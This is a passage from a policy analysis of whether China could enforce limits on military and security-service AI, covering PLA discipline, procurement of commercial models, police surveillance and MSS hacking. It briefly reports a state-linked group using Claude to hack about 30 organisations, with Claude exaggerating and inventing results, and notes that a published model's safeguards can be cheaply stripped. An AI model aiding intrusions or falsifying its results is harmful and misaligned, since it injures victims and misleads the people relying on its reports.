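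Even then, the army could keep selling some services to civilians, such as hospital care and song-and-dance performances. In November 2015, under Xi, the Party and the PLA announced that these services would end within three years (*PLA Divestiture 2.0*). By 30 June 2018 the army had closed 106,000 such programmes, nearly the whole target, according to a *PLA Daily* report cited in China Daily's *PLA ends over 100,000 paid service programs* (2018). A State Council circular published that June set a final deadline of the end of the year, but allowed some services to continue as part of military-civilian integration.

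Xi's order seems to have gone better than Jiang's, although the figures come from the army itself. Both cases suggest that the PLA mostly obeys a direct order from the chairman but evades part of it, especially where units lose something they value. The army held back about 15% of its businesses even though a hotel or a trading company has an address, customers and a tax record. A forbidden AI model is much easier to hide, and an exception for integration with civilian industry would make hiding it easier still.

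Hu's group is an encouraging precedent in one respect, because the army let civilians supervise a process that exposed its finances and led to criminal investigations of senior officers. A joint inspectorate for military AI would therefore be less new to China than it sounds.

### The reorganisation of 2015–2016

Xi's reorganisation of the army is also good evidence that he can command it. Besides abolishing the four general departments, he replaced seven military regions with five theatre commands and cut 300,000 people (NDU Press, 2019). Many officers lost their posts, and some lost the institutions where they had made their careers. There was grumbling, but the army carried out the plan.

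The Party must rely on an army that knows far more than it does about military work, which Kou describes as a principal–agent problem. In *Xi Jinping in Command*, Kou considers whether Xi has solved this problem by concentrating power in himself. He has probably solved the part that concerns authority. But while Xi could easily check whether the general departments had closed, he would need specialists to check whether a laboratory had stayed below a computing limit, and concentrating power does not provide them.

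### The purges and the vacant seats

In October 2022 the Party named a CMC of seven men. Four years later, two were left.

| Member | Post in the CMC | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping | Chairman | In office |
| Zhang Youxia | Vice-chairman | Investigated January 2026, expelled from the Party |
| He Weidong | Vice-chairman | Expelled October 2025 |
| Li Shangfu | Member; defence minister from March 2023 | Dismissed October 2023, expelled 2024 |
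| Liu Zhenli | Member; chief of the Joint Staff Department | Investigated January 2026, expelled from the Party |
| Miao Hua | Member; head of political work | Suspended November 2024, expelled October 2025 |
| Zhang Shengmin | Member; head of discipline inspection | Vice-chairman since October 2025 |

The formal removal of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli took most of 2026. China removed them from the state CMC on 28 August, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026). On 21 September the Party's leaders decided to expel them, and their cases went to military prosecutors. The official charges, reported in Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026), include forming cliques, dishonesty towards the Party and taking huge bribes in return for promotions.

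Xi has been filling posts lower down. In July he promoted two officers to full general and made one of them, Zhang Shuguang, head of the army's anti-corruption body (AsiaOne's *China's Xi taps new military anti-graft chief, promotes 2 generals* (2026)). By August newly promoted generals had taken over some key commands, but observers told CNA that acting or unconfirmed officers appeared to hold many other senior posts (*What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026)). Lim cites an estimate that barely a fifth of the army's key leadership positions had permanent holders.

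The CMC itself stayed almost empty. In August, Lim observed that Xi could refill it at a single meeting of the Party's Central Committee. The committee met from 26 to 29 October and confirmed 33 expulsions from the Party, including those of Zhang Youxia and Liu. It also promoted ten people to full membership, but Caixin's list of personnel changes includes nobody new for the CMC. On 4 November Mann (2026), in *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers*, still counted two of the seven seats as filled. Xi evidently could have refilled the commission and did not, which fits Lim's suggestion that he either accepts the damage or regards the commission as largely ceremonial.

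The vacancies do not prevent Xi from giving orders. As Mulvenon explains, the constitution sets no minimum number of members and gives the chairman overall responsibility, so his signature should be enough. Lim argues that two people cannot function as a Party committee, but this affects deliberation more than Xi's authority.

The purges show that no general is safe. Zhang Youxia fell even though his father had served with Xi's father and an officer had once called the two sons "sworn brothers". The Jamestown Foundation's *Late Stalinism in Beijing* interprets his fall as the removal of the last separate source of authority in the army. If Xi chose to punish an officer for breaching an AI promise, neither rank nor family connections would protect that officer, so the third test for a binding commitment, that a breach has consequences, looks easy to meet.

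However, the purges are weaker evidence that officers do what Xi tells them. On the day of the January announcement, *PLA Daily* accused Zhang and Liu of "seriously trampling on" the chairman responsibility system. The Party had made a similar charge against Guo Boxiong and Xu Caihou, two vice-chairmen from the Hu years. If the charge against Zhang was true, China's highest-ranking general disregarded the system meant to give Xi the final say, years after Xi had written it into the Party's charter. If it was a pretext, as Snape half suspects, officers can lose their careers for reasons unrelated to obedience, so the threat of dismissal gives them less reason to obey any particular rule.

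### Episodes that surprised the leaders, or seemed to

Foreign officials have several times wondered whether China's leaders knew what their army was doing. In an early case that Mulvenon mentions, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft in April 2001, and the army apparently controlled and manipulated the details that reached civilian leaders during the crisis. He thinks this damaged trust on both sides.

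On 11 January 2007 China destroyed one of its own old weather satellites with a missile, scattering thousands of pieces of debris in orbit. The foreign ministry did not confirm the test for 12 days. Stephen Hadley, the American national security adviser, publicly asked how far up the Chinese government knowledge and approval of the test had gone. One explanation is that President Hu Jintao had approved the programme but not this test or its date. Another is that Hu knew everything and nobody had told the diplomats. A third is that the leaders knew but had not expected such an outcry and needed time to agree on what to say. China had tested the missile before without hitting a satellite, so it is hard to believe that Hu had never heard of the programme. The long silence is better evidence that the army had not consulted the foreign ministry than that Hu was unaware of the programme.

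Four years later to the day, China's new J-20 stealth fighter made its first known flight, a few hours before Hu met the American defence secretary, Robert Gates, in Beijing. When Gates asked about it, Hu replied that the flight had nothing to do with the visit. Gates came away thinking that the civilians in the room had been surprised. The air force may have wanted to embarrass Gates or Hu, or the test team may have flown when the aircraft and the weather were ready, without considering the visit. Hu may also have been pretending to be surprised, since photographs of the aircraft on its runway had been online for weeks.

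In early 2023 a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States until an American fighter shot it down off South Carolina on 4 February. The US government said it was a surveillance balloon linked to the PLA, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing. China said it was a civilian weather airship that had blown off course. In June, President Biden said Xi had not known the balloon was there and had found the incident embarrassing. The most plausible account is that Xi, or someone close to him, had approved a balloon programme, and that nobody asked him about individual flights or warned him when the wind took one over Montana. No public evidence supports some commentators' suspicion that officers sent the balloon to spoil Blinken's visit.

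The satellite test and the J-20 flight are poor guides to Xi's army, because both took place under Hu, when the vice-chairmen had much more freedom. The balloon is more troubling, since it flew more than five years after the chairman responsibility system entered the Party's charter. There is no evidence that officers disobeyed an order in any of the three cases. The army seems to have gone ahead with an approved programme without asking whether the timing would cause trouble abroad. An AI promise could easily fail in the same way if a laboratory continued a project that Xi had approved years earlier and nobody noticed that it conflicted with what he had since promised an American president.

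### What corruption hid from Xi

Corruption is stronger evidence of what the leadership did not know, because it went on for years in the parts of the army that Xi cared about most. In July 2023 he replaced the commander and the political commissar of the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based nuclear missiles, with officers from the navy and the air force. The Fletcher Forum's *The Personalist Republic of China* treats the dismissals as a sign of Xi's continuing effort to monitor even the most sensitive units. The dismissals also suggest that earlier monitoring had failed.

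The same month, the CMC's Equipment Development Department asked the public for tips about corruption in military purchasing since October 2017. This department would have to write any AI limit into contracts and tests. Li Shangfu had run it for most of that period, and Xi had made him defence minister only that March. Given how quickly Li fell, it seems more likely that Xi did not know about the corruption when he promoted him than that he knew and did not mind until later.

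In January 2024 Bloomberg reported American intelligence findings that some Chinese missiles held water instead of fuel and that the lids on some silos in western China did not work properly. Several outside experts doubted the claim about water, partly because many modern Chinese missiles use solid fuel, but the claim about the lids is easier to believe. If it is right, somebody certified faulty silos in a force whose readiness mattered as much to Xi as anything in the army. A certificate that a military model had stayed below a computing limit would be easier to fake, and fewer people could detect the fraud.

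### Surer orders, worse reports

Snape gives reasons to think the empty CMC matters less than it seems. Xi is also commander-in-chief of the joint operations centre, which gives him a direct line to the theatre commands, and much of the expertise needed to carry out his orders is now in those commands. Powerful vice-chairmen could once delay or reinterpret what the chairman wanted, but most of them are gone, so fewer people can obstruct his orders.

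Others worry more about whether Xi receives accurate reports from the army. In Lim's summary, Rob Pierce predicts that officers afraid of visible failure will script their exercises and exaggerate their readiness, and Christopher Nye expects the loss of informal networks to leave Xi deciding on information "divorced from reality". Joel Wuthnow considers the disruption temporary and is more concerned about the late 2020s, when better-qualified commanders may have less standing to argue with Xi. None of them writes about AI restraint, but Pierce's and Nye's predictions about reporting apply to it directly.

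A 2017 CMC circular, which Mulvenon quotes from state media, told the army to follow Xi's command, answer to his order "and never worry him". The last phrase was probably meant to tell the army to be dependable, but an officer with an awkward compliance report could take it as a reason not to pass the report up.

Which effect is stronger depends on the promise. The vacancies probably make a simple prohibition, such as a ban on connecting AI to nuclear launch, more reliable, because Xi can give the order directly, few units are involved and their officers have strong reasons to obey. Poor reporting would do more to weaken a limit on training AI models. Hundreds of laboratories might have to declare their work, and acting commanders who want permanent jobs would sign the declarations. Zhang Shengmin, the only general left beside Xi, has spent his career investigating officers, not weapons research.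 He would be well placed to punish a violation once somebody had found it.

### Whether Xi would keep wanting it

The chairman responsibility system makes it easier for Xi both to keep a promise and to drop it. If he signed an order limiting military AI and then quietly approved an exception, no general could refuse to carry it out because Xi had promised the Americans otherwise. Snape writes that even questioning one of Xi's decisions on military reform could count as a basic form of disloyalty. Domestic enforcement would therefore work against officers who broke the promise without Xi's approval, but not against Xi himself.

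Xi would keep such a promise only if doing so served his interests. In his 2015 article, Mulvenon noted that a leader who takes responsibility for everything has nobody to share the blame with. By that logic, a Chinese breach should hurt Xi, since he could not plausibly blame it on a general acting alone. But foreign governments may accept that excuse because they want relations to recover. In 2023, President Biden said that Xi had not known about the Chinese balloon that flew over the United States.

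A promise could also weaken without anyone deciding to cheat. Xi gets the PLA's reports on American AI from officers who want better tools, which gives them a strong incentive to report that the United States is racing ahead. He might come to believe that the United States had already abandoned the limit and that the limit was a mistake.

### A pledge after Xi

Xi is 73 and has no obvious successor. The Associated Press wrote in its report on the October meeting, carried by ABC News, that he is widely expected to win a fourth five-year term as Party leader in about a year. That would take him to 2032, so a pledge he made now could have his personal backing for some time. It is unclear who would command the army if he fell ill or died.

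Official doctrine now holds that the Party's leader must also chair the CMC, but China has often split the two posts. Deng Xiaoping chaired the CMC through most of the 1980s while other men served as general secretary. Jiang handed the Party leadership to Hu in 2002 but remained CMC chairman until 2004, by which time he was no longer on the Central Committee. According to Snape, different people held the two posts for more than a third of the three decades between 1981 and Xi's accession.

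If Xi stepped down as general secretary but kept command of the army, his promise might still bind it, but foreign governments would be negotiating with a new general secretary who could not give the army orders. Xi's own doctrine is supposed to rule this out, though he could presumably make an exception for himself. If he gave up all his posts at once, his successor might not control the army despite holding the titles. Hu had a similar problem because the vice-chairmen he inherited owed their careers to Jiang.

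Jiang's ban on army businesses lasted through Hu's leadership, and Xi extended it to hospitals and song-and-dance troupes 17 years after Jiang's speech. By then it was in written orders and defence budgets, and too many officials had worked on it for it to be forgotten. A CMC regulation on military AI could last in the same way, because a successor would have to repeal it in writing. The Shenzhen agreement on human involvement in military decisions has no published text, so a successor could drop it without having to repeal anything.

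## State arms companies and private suppliers of military AI

An order from the Central Military Commission (CMC) binds soldiers, but companies and universities outside the army build much of its AI. Beijing might therefore be able to restrain the army without giving it orders, by limiting the civilian laboratories that supply it. This would work only if the army could not get the same technology elsewhere.

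### The state arms groups

The largest state arms makers specialize in different fields. China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC) makes radars, command systems and software that lets drones fly in swarms. China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC) builds missiles and, through a subsidiary, the Rainbow series of combat drones. NORINCO makes land weapons, the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC) makes aircraft, and China State Shipbuilding Corporation makes warships.

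The state-assets commission, a civilian agency, directly owns and controls AVIC, according to the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, which USC reproduces. The commission also owns the other four companies.

Civilian AI rules barely affect the groups' military work. The filing rules cover only services to the public. The 2026 ethics measures do reach research by state companies, but the industry ministry would presumably be in charge of the expert review for an arms maker. That ministry also oversees the "Seven Sons of National Defence", universities that work closely with the PLA, so one civilian ministry has formal authority over a good share of China's military AI research. Because it is also responsible for getting weapons built, it is unlikely to impose restraint unless someone above it insists.

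### Who wins the army's AI contracts

For their September 2025 study, McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 notices from 2023 and 2024 in which the PLA announced the winner of an AI-related contract. They found the notices with keyword searches and a language model, and checked a sample by hand. They defined "AI-related" broadly enough to include drones, virtual-reality trainers and logistics software. At least one contract went to each of 1,560 organisations. They looked closely at the 338 that won two or more, after crediting subsidiaries' contracts to their parent companies where they could.

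| Type of supplier | Organisations | Contracts | Total stated value | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

(The study's other figures imply the number of contracts for state companies. The values leave out notices that gave no price.)

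Nontraditional vendors, meaning companies that report no state ownership, make up nearly three-quarters of these suppliers and won the most contracts, but state companies took about 63% of the money. Of the 15 organisations with the most contracts, 11 were state companies or research institutions with ties to the defence sector. CETC won 90 contracts, while only one nontraditional vendor, the speech-technology company iFlytek Digital, won as many as 20. The conglomerates' research institutes won 121 contracts worth $132.9 million, more than half of the state companies' total.

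Most of the private vendors are young and small. Two-thirds were founded after 2010, and private vendors make up 208 of the 214 firms with less than $10 million in registered capital. They typically sell drones, simulators or image-analysis software. Sichuan Tengden sold the Rocket Force a medium-sized combat drone, one of the first known cases of a private company supplying the PLA with a complete weapon system. Firms this small do not train frontier models, and a limit on very large training runs would not affect most of their products. The PLA's growing use of private suppliers is therefore weak evidence that it depends on China's leading AI laboratories.

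Civilian universities also do military work. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 15 contracts, and Tsinghua University won seven, including one for software that generates virtual targets for testing drones. East China Normal University, which an Australian think tank rates as a low-risk partner for foreign researchers, won five. Civilian authorities supervise these universities and could tell them to stop, but the army could then take the work to the Seven Sons or its own institutes.

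The notices cover a small and probably unrepresentative part of what the army buys. Those that gave a price total $535.5 million over two years, while China spends several hundred billion dollars a year on its armed forces. The records omit secret contracts and some notices from early 2023. The army also uses public tenders to reach companies it has not worked with before, so newcomers probably make up a larger share of these records than of its purchasing as a whole. The label "nontraditional" relies on companies' own descriptions of themselves, and McFaul and colleagues think many of these companies almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state.

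### Small projects, quickly

Award notices contain little information about what the army wants the technology to do, so Probasco and colleagues studied more than 9,000 requests for proposals from the same two years. One was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once, over distances of more than 200 miles. Another was for software to predict how certain kinds of events would develop. None was for a major weapon. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that the army was experimenting.

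According to the study, one reason for turning to commercial firms is that the conglomerates have struggled to develop this kind of technology themselves. The study's evidence is hard to check, since the requests are no longer online and it does not cite individual documents because they are sensitive. It also does not count the requests involving each kind of AI, so the share that needed a large language model is unknown.

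According to the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, the same three researchers wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that the PLA is "not waiting for AI breakthroughs" and is betting on incremental gains. If that is right, much of its AI programme could continue under a strict cap on frontier training. A drone that recognises ships, for example, depends far more on good pictures of ships and a modest computer than on a more advanced frontier model.

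### Commercial models on military networks

The army does draw on China's leading laboratories for language models. The earliest known request was an October 2024 procurement notice for models from the Beijing company Zhipu for use on a military office network, according to *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (IANS, 2026), which summarises an investigation by two committees of the US House of Representatives.

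DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, became the favourite after its models attracted worldwide attention in early 2025. Reuters (2025) found signs of its models in a dozen PLA tenders from that year, and of Alibaba's Qwen in only one. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, counted dozens of procurement documents over six months that asked for tools built on DeepSeek. That number is tiny compared with the around 25,000 notices the army's purchasing platform publishes each day.

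Private companies won most of the DeepSeek contracts, and they don't have to train a model to do so. One of the biggest winners, 100 Trust, is a hardware company from Shanxi that sells servers with Huawei chips and has clearance for secret projects. It later received a one-year ban from military procurement for submitting false bidding documents, which shows that the army can punish a supplier.

By April 2026 the evidence covered a wider range of tasks. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes requests to use DeepSeek for translation, flight-path analysis, propaganda and commanding groups of unmanned vehicles. A unit in Anhui province wanted a hacker training ground that could work with DeepSeek and other large models and had functions for "intelligent attack". The following month, according to IANS, another military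 project required models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax to run on an internal network without internet access, where they would develop software and AI agents.

The state arms makers use the same models. NORINCO's P60, a military vehicle that can carry out support tasks by itself at 50 kilometres per hour, runs on DeepSeek. A senior engineer at AVIC's aircraft design institute in Shenyang said his team used DeepSeek for research. The police are trying it too, mostly for drafting documents.

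These records show what the army wanted to buy, but much less about what it uses. Reuters could not confirm that all the products existed, and the House committees identified no live operation in which the army had used DeepSeek. Cheung and Lau quote complaints from some of the army's own specialists about small test samples, unsteady response times and a tendency to assign targets too aggressively. Still, requests from so many units over nearly two years are hard to explain unless officers find the models useful.

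It is also unclear how much the laboratories are involved. An American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence services, but tenders cannot show this, because anyone can download the models. The House committees reported that people associated with a cyber intelligence unit of the PLA had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the unit and Zhipu, but did not say what the visitors discussed.

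### Whether a limit on laboratories would limit the army

CNAS names seven leading Chinese AI developers, all of them commercial companies: Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu. McFaul and Bresnick write that, to their knowledge, commercial laboratories, not the government, build China's most capable models. They conclude that slowing those laboratories would eventually slow the army's use of advanced AI. They are arguing for American controls on chip exports, but their reasoning applies equally to limits China places on its own companies.

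A cap on civilian training runs would affect the army slowly. If China stopped all civilian runs above some threshold on 1 January 2027, the unit that asked for four families of models on an isolated network would keep the models it had, train them further on military data, connect them to better software and run more copies. By 2029 it would probably be getting much more out of them, but it would still be building on models from 2026. If the laboratories had continued, it would have had several newer generations to choose from.

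A cap's effect on the PLA depends on how good the existing models are. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) describes how most Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights, the numerical values learned in training. Nobody can recall the weights once they are published. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reports an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest published model could build complete cyberattack tools by itself. The model was about as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which five months earlier had seemed too dangerous for general release. A user can remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. A cap imposed now would therefore leave the PLA with very strong hacking tools.

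A ban on publishing models would not keep them from the PLA. Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, but the PLA could still ask the company for a copy. The company would at least know about that request. When a model is published, the developer does not know that a military unit has it and cannot switch it off.

The PLA can also learn from American models. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) reports on a review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents involving distillation, or training a small model on the answers of a larger one. *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) describes one case in which researchers from a PLA intelligence and cyber unit had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then trained a Chinese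 model on the summaries. The finished system could run entirely inside military networks. If only China observed a cap, the PLA could still gain from some American progress through distillation, though a joint cap would leave less to copy. Distilled models also remain weaker than their sources. Trevor Koverko, co-founder of an AI data company, described distillation as transferring selected abilities, "not achieving independence from frontier AI".

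The most serious objection to capping only commercial laboratories is that the state could pay for its own AI training. It already supports commercial developers through investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. The government could move the laboratories' engineers and chips into an institute of CETC, a state arms conglomerate, and continue training there. A limit meant to reach the army through its suppliers therefore has to cover the conglomerates too.

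There is little public evidence that the army is building its own frontier model. The chip purchases in its tenders are small. In May 2025, one laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100 chips to use with versions of DeepSeek and Qwen, and another unit asked for time on a supplier's supercomputer. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of such chips. These records would not show secret purchases, but an army with a strong model of its own would have less reason to ask for four commercial ones.

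The army can now get good models for free, but a cap on laboratories would change its incentives. While laboratories publish better models every few months, a military training programme would be expensive and its models would fall behind. If the laboratories stopped, such a programme would be the army's only way to get better models. The state arms conglomerates' poor record in AI suggests that it would start slowly, unless it took over the staff of a leading laboratory. A limit on laboratories would probably hold the army back for some time, and for longer if it also covered chips.

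### The precedent of missile and nuclear exports

China has previously promised to restrain its state arms companies. They sold missiles widely in the 1980s, and in the 1990s Beijing repeatedly pledged to the United States that it would restrict exports of missiles and nuclear technology. The standard account is Evan Medeiros's *Reluctant Restraint* (2007).

In February 1992 China confirmed in writing that it would follow the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement among supplier countries to restrict exports of missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. In return, the United States lifted sanctions on two Chinese aerospace companies. American intelligence soon had reports of Chinese M-11 missiles reaching Pakistan, and in August 1993 the United States imposed new sanctions over missile technology sold to Pakistan.

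China and the United States disagreed partly over what China had promised. The M-11 had an advertised range of about 280 kilometres, so Chinese officials could say that the guidelines did not cover it. American officials replied that the missile would fly further with a lighter warhead. China accepted that argument in October 1994, when it agreed to judge missiles by their "inherent" capability. An AI threshold would invite similar disputes, such as whether two training runs just below the limit count as one run above it.

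The nuclear case concerned a much smaller deal. A few years after China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, a subsidiary of its state nuclear corporation sold about 5,000 ring magnets, parts for the centrifuges that enrich uranium, to a Pakistani laboratory outside international inspection. The sale was worth only about $70,000, so it is quite plausible that no senior official had heard of it. The United States decided against sanctions because it lacked evidence that China's leaders had known about the sale, and in May 1996 China promised not to assist uninspected nuclear facilities.

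Until the late 1990s, few published rules governed the companies' exports. China issued regulations on nuclear exports in 1997. In November 2000 it promised not to help other countries build missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons. In August 2002, more than ten years after first telling the United States that it would observe the missile guidelines, it published missile export regulations with a list of controlled goods. These required exporters to register and obtain licences, even for unlisted goods if they knew that the buyer wanted them for missiles.

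The regulations did not end the trade, and in 2003 the United States sanctioned NORINCO for helping Iran's missile programme. Over time, however, Chinese sales of complete missiles of this class became rare, although reports of deals with Saudi Arabia continued. The remaining problem was increasingly parts and materials from smaller sellers. The best known of them, a private trader called Li Fangwei, supplied Iran's missile programme for years. In 2014 the United States offered $5 million for information leading to his arrest, but China never handed him over.

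Medeiros attributes much of the improvement to American pressure and inducements, but he also stresses that China at first lacked the officials and procedures to police its exporters. The early pledges only partly changed the companies' conduct. They worked better once exporters needed licences that the government could refuse, and once sanctions cost the companies business. A cap on AI training that consisted only of a summit statement would start with about as little enforcement as the missile pledge had in 1992.

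Restraint may well be harder for military AI than for missile exports. Beijing could give up missile exports without weakening its own forces, whereas limits on military AI would deny the PLA something it wants for itself. Foreign intelligence services could also look for exported missile parts in ports and at the buyer's factories, but a Chinese company that installs a Chinese model on a PLA network sends nothing across a border for them to find.

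## The Ministry of State Security and the Ministry of Public Security

The Ministry of State Security (MSS) breaks into computers abroad, where foreign companies and governments can sometimes catch it. Hacking is therefore one of the few areas where outsiders have been able to check whether a Chinese promise changed a secret service's behavior. The Ministry of Public Security (MPS), which manages the police, works mostly inside China, but its local bureaus like to advertise their AI.

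### What the police do with AI

Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) give the fullest recent account in *The party's AI*, a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra. They read police announcements, tenders, company filings and job advertisements, mostly to find out what changed between 2023 and 2025. They also tested several Chinese models.

Most police AI predates ChatGPT and consists of software that recognises faces, vehicles and crowds in video. In 2020 a system in Hangzhou matched a man on the street with a wanted fugitive, and officers arrested him within 17 minutes. Pudong, a district of Shanghai, runs a "City Brain" that tracks 150 indicators, from emergency calls to rubbish disposal. By 2021 it had at least 290,000 cameras. In 2023 one town in the district issued a tender for a platform that would detect illegally parked cars and raise an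 alarm when a crowd gathered, without specifying which kinds of crowd. Baidu won the contract.

Language models arrived in early 2025. Hangzhou added DeepSeek's R1 to its city system that February, and police in Weiyuan, a county in Gansu province, announced that theirs could analyse suspects' movements to help decide where to send officers. Cheung and Lau describe models that combine case data, write incident reports and advise officers on the street, but they say that most of these uses are still trials and that local bureaus remain very labour-intensive.

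Police also want to predict trouble. A Shanghai newspaper reported in 2019 that a "Public Security Brain" with more than 700,000 sensors would help officers manage risks before emergencies happened. In Xinjiang, police used software to help decide whom to detain. Early versions wrongly marked some people as high-risk, and officers had orders to follow the software without question. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that a user with suspected links to a Chinese government body had asked ChatGPT to help draft a proposal for comparing travel bookings with police records to give early warning of journeys by Uyghurs.

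After an arrest, the data can pass to prosecutors and judges. In 2017 the Party's Central Political and Legal Affairs Commission told Shanghai to develop a case-management system, the "206 System", which the speech-technology company iFlytek built. It combines records from police, prosecutors and courts and helps assess whether a suspect meets the conditions for arrest. Two academics with inside access found that it used more than 50 variables, including a suspect's occupation, assets and credit history. Defendants learned what the system had recommended, but not what data it used or how accurate it was.

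China's Supreme People's Court promised in 2022 that AI would assist with rulings but never make them. A newer system for Shanghai's prosecutors formally keeps to that principle. But a prosecutor who rejects the model's recommendation to prosecute has to explain why and complete an approval form, while one who accepts it doesn't have to give an explanation. Busy prosecutors will probably agree with the model more often than they would if they had to justify either choice. China could keep a promise of human control over weapons in the same way, by requiring an officer's formal approval for each target and an explanation for every refusal.

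### What the ASPI study can and cannot establish

Ryan and colleagues tested how models describe politically sensitive pictures. They used 160 images on 12 subjects, such as the Tiananmen Square protests and the 2019 Hong Kong protests, plus some harmless ones for comparison. They showed these to four Chinese models, two of them through two different hosting services, and to OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for descriptions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and ran each test three times.

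The Chinese models refused or left out sensitive details more often than the American ones, and Alibaba's Qwen showed the strongest signs of censorship. Some Chinese models refused even when run on American servers, so at least part of the censorship is in the model itself. ChatGPT also moderated its answers, while Gemini answered most openly.

A national standard requires public chatbots to refuse at least 95% of the questions that they should refuse, including ones that incite subversion. Police who monitor dissidents need a model that will discuss those subjects, so their bureaus would presumably have to retrain a commercial model or buy a special version. Either would take far less computing power than a frontier training run.

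The state has already begun to pay for models that the market does not supply. Commercial models are poor at Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean because few customers in China need those languages. In 2023, the education ministry established a laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing that develops models in all four. One of the laboratory's goals is a "public-opinion prevention and control platform" that finds sensitive topics online and tracks how they spread. Such models are unlikely to come near any computing threshold, because there is much less text in these languages than in Chinese.

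The experiment is stronger evidence than the study's account of policing, which relies heavily on what police and their suppliers say about themselves. Ryan and colleagues did not test those claims, and they warn that some of the claimed capabilities may be marketing or propaganda. Companies seeking contracts and police chiefs seeking promotion have reason to exaggerate. The researchers also chose the areas they considered most revealing, so the study cannot show how common these systems are across China. The Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group, funded the study.

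### The police as regulator

The MPS uses AI and also helps write the rules for civilian AI. Since 2018, the police and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) have jointly required security assessments from online services that can shape opinion or mobilise people, and the services must send the reports to both authorities. The police therefore receive information about commercial AI services that does not reach foreign governments or most Chinese ministries.

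The facial-recognition rules that the CAC and the MPS issued together in March 2025 illustrate the double role. A company may not make a face scan the only way to verify a customer if another method would work. No one may install facial-recognition cameras in a public place unless they are needed for public security. The second rule restricts hotels and shopping centres but hardly restricts the police, because public security is their job.

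The MPS would probably be a strong enforcer of AI limits on companies. It has officers in every county who can detain people, which the CAC cannot do. If Beijing outlawed unlicensed training runs, laboratories would have more to fear from the police than from an internet regulator. But a limit on surveillance or predictive policing would require the MPS to restrict its own bureaus.

Purchasing makes such a limit harder to apply. Local bureaus and governments buy many of the systems, which range from a county's DeepSeek platform to the more than 560 police drones that Jiujiang, a city in Jiangxi province, reported in 2024. The military buys new weapons through a central procurement system, but a minister's order on police AI would have to reach many small buyers. Those buyers would have a strong incentive to relabel a forbidden tool as something else, such as traffic management, and one system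 in Pudong already serves both policing and traffic management.

### Evidence about the MSS

Much less is known about AI at the MSS. The evidence comes mostly from leaks, American criminal cases and AI companies that caught hackers using their products, and none of it describes the ministry's AI programme as a whole.

The New York Times published one of the few direct accounts in December 2023, using internal memos of meetings between intelligence officers and technology contractors. The officers complained that the cameras in Beijing's embassy district did not do enough to track foreign diplomats and spies. They wanted an AI program that would combine camera footage with licence plates, phone data and contact lists to instantly produce a file on anyone of interest. The memos are good evidence of what the officers wanted in about 2020–2022, but weaker evidence that the system worked.

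In February 2024, someone posted hundreds of files from i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, online. i-Soon's customers included the MSS, the police and the army. American prosecutors charged eight i-Soon employees and two MPS officers in March 2025. According to the prosecutors, the company worked with at least 43 MSS and MPS bureaus and billed roughly $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. Bureaus ordered some of the work, but i-Soon also stole data on its own initiative and then looked for a buyer. The files are mostly about ordinary hacking and surveillance tools, so they are better evidence of how the ministries buy from contractors than of their AI.

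In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI reported that two groups with links to the Chinese state had used language models for research, translation and help with code. In November 2025 Anthropic reported a more serious case, in which a group it judged with high confidence to be Chinese state-sponsored had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions. Claude also exaggerated some results and invented others. China denied involvement, and Anthropic did not name the ministry or army unit behind the group, so the case is only suggestive evidence about the MSS.

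The hackers used an American model, so a Chinese limit on training at Chinese laboratories would not have stopped them. Anthropic could see what they were doing and close their accounts. If they had run a Chinese model on a private server, its developer would not have seen their activity.

The MSS's public message about AI focuses on what foreigners might do with it. In August 2025 the ministry warned on its WeChat account that attackers could poison the data used to train models. It cited research in which a data set with 0.01% false text increased a model's harmful output by 11.2%. Such warnings suggest that the ministry would support rules on data security and testing. They do not mention its own use of AI, and a service that worries about data poisoning may well be interested in using it against foreign models.

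Testing AI models could even help the MSS's hackers. Since September 2021 companies in China have had to report newly discovered software flaws to the industry ministry within 48 hours, and researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found in 2023 that the reports also reached organisations with ties to the MSS. The MSS already helps test civilian AI for cyber vulnerabilities. If a restraint commitment required every powerful model to be tested for hacking ability, the MSS might be among the first to learn which models are most capable.

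### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

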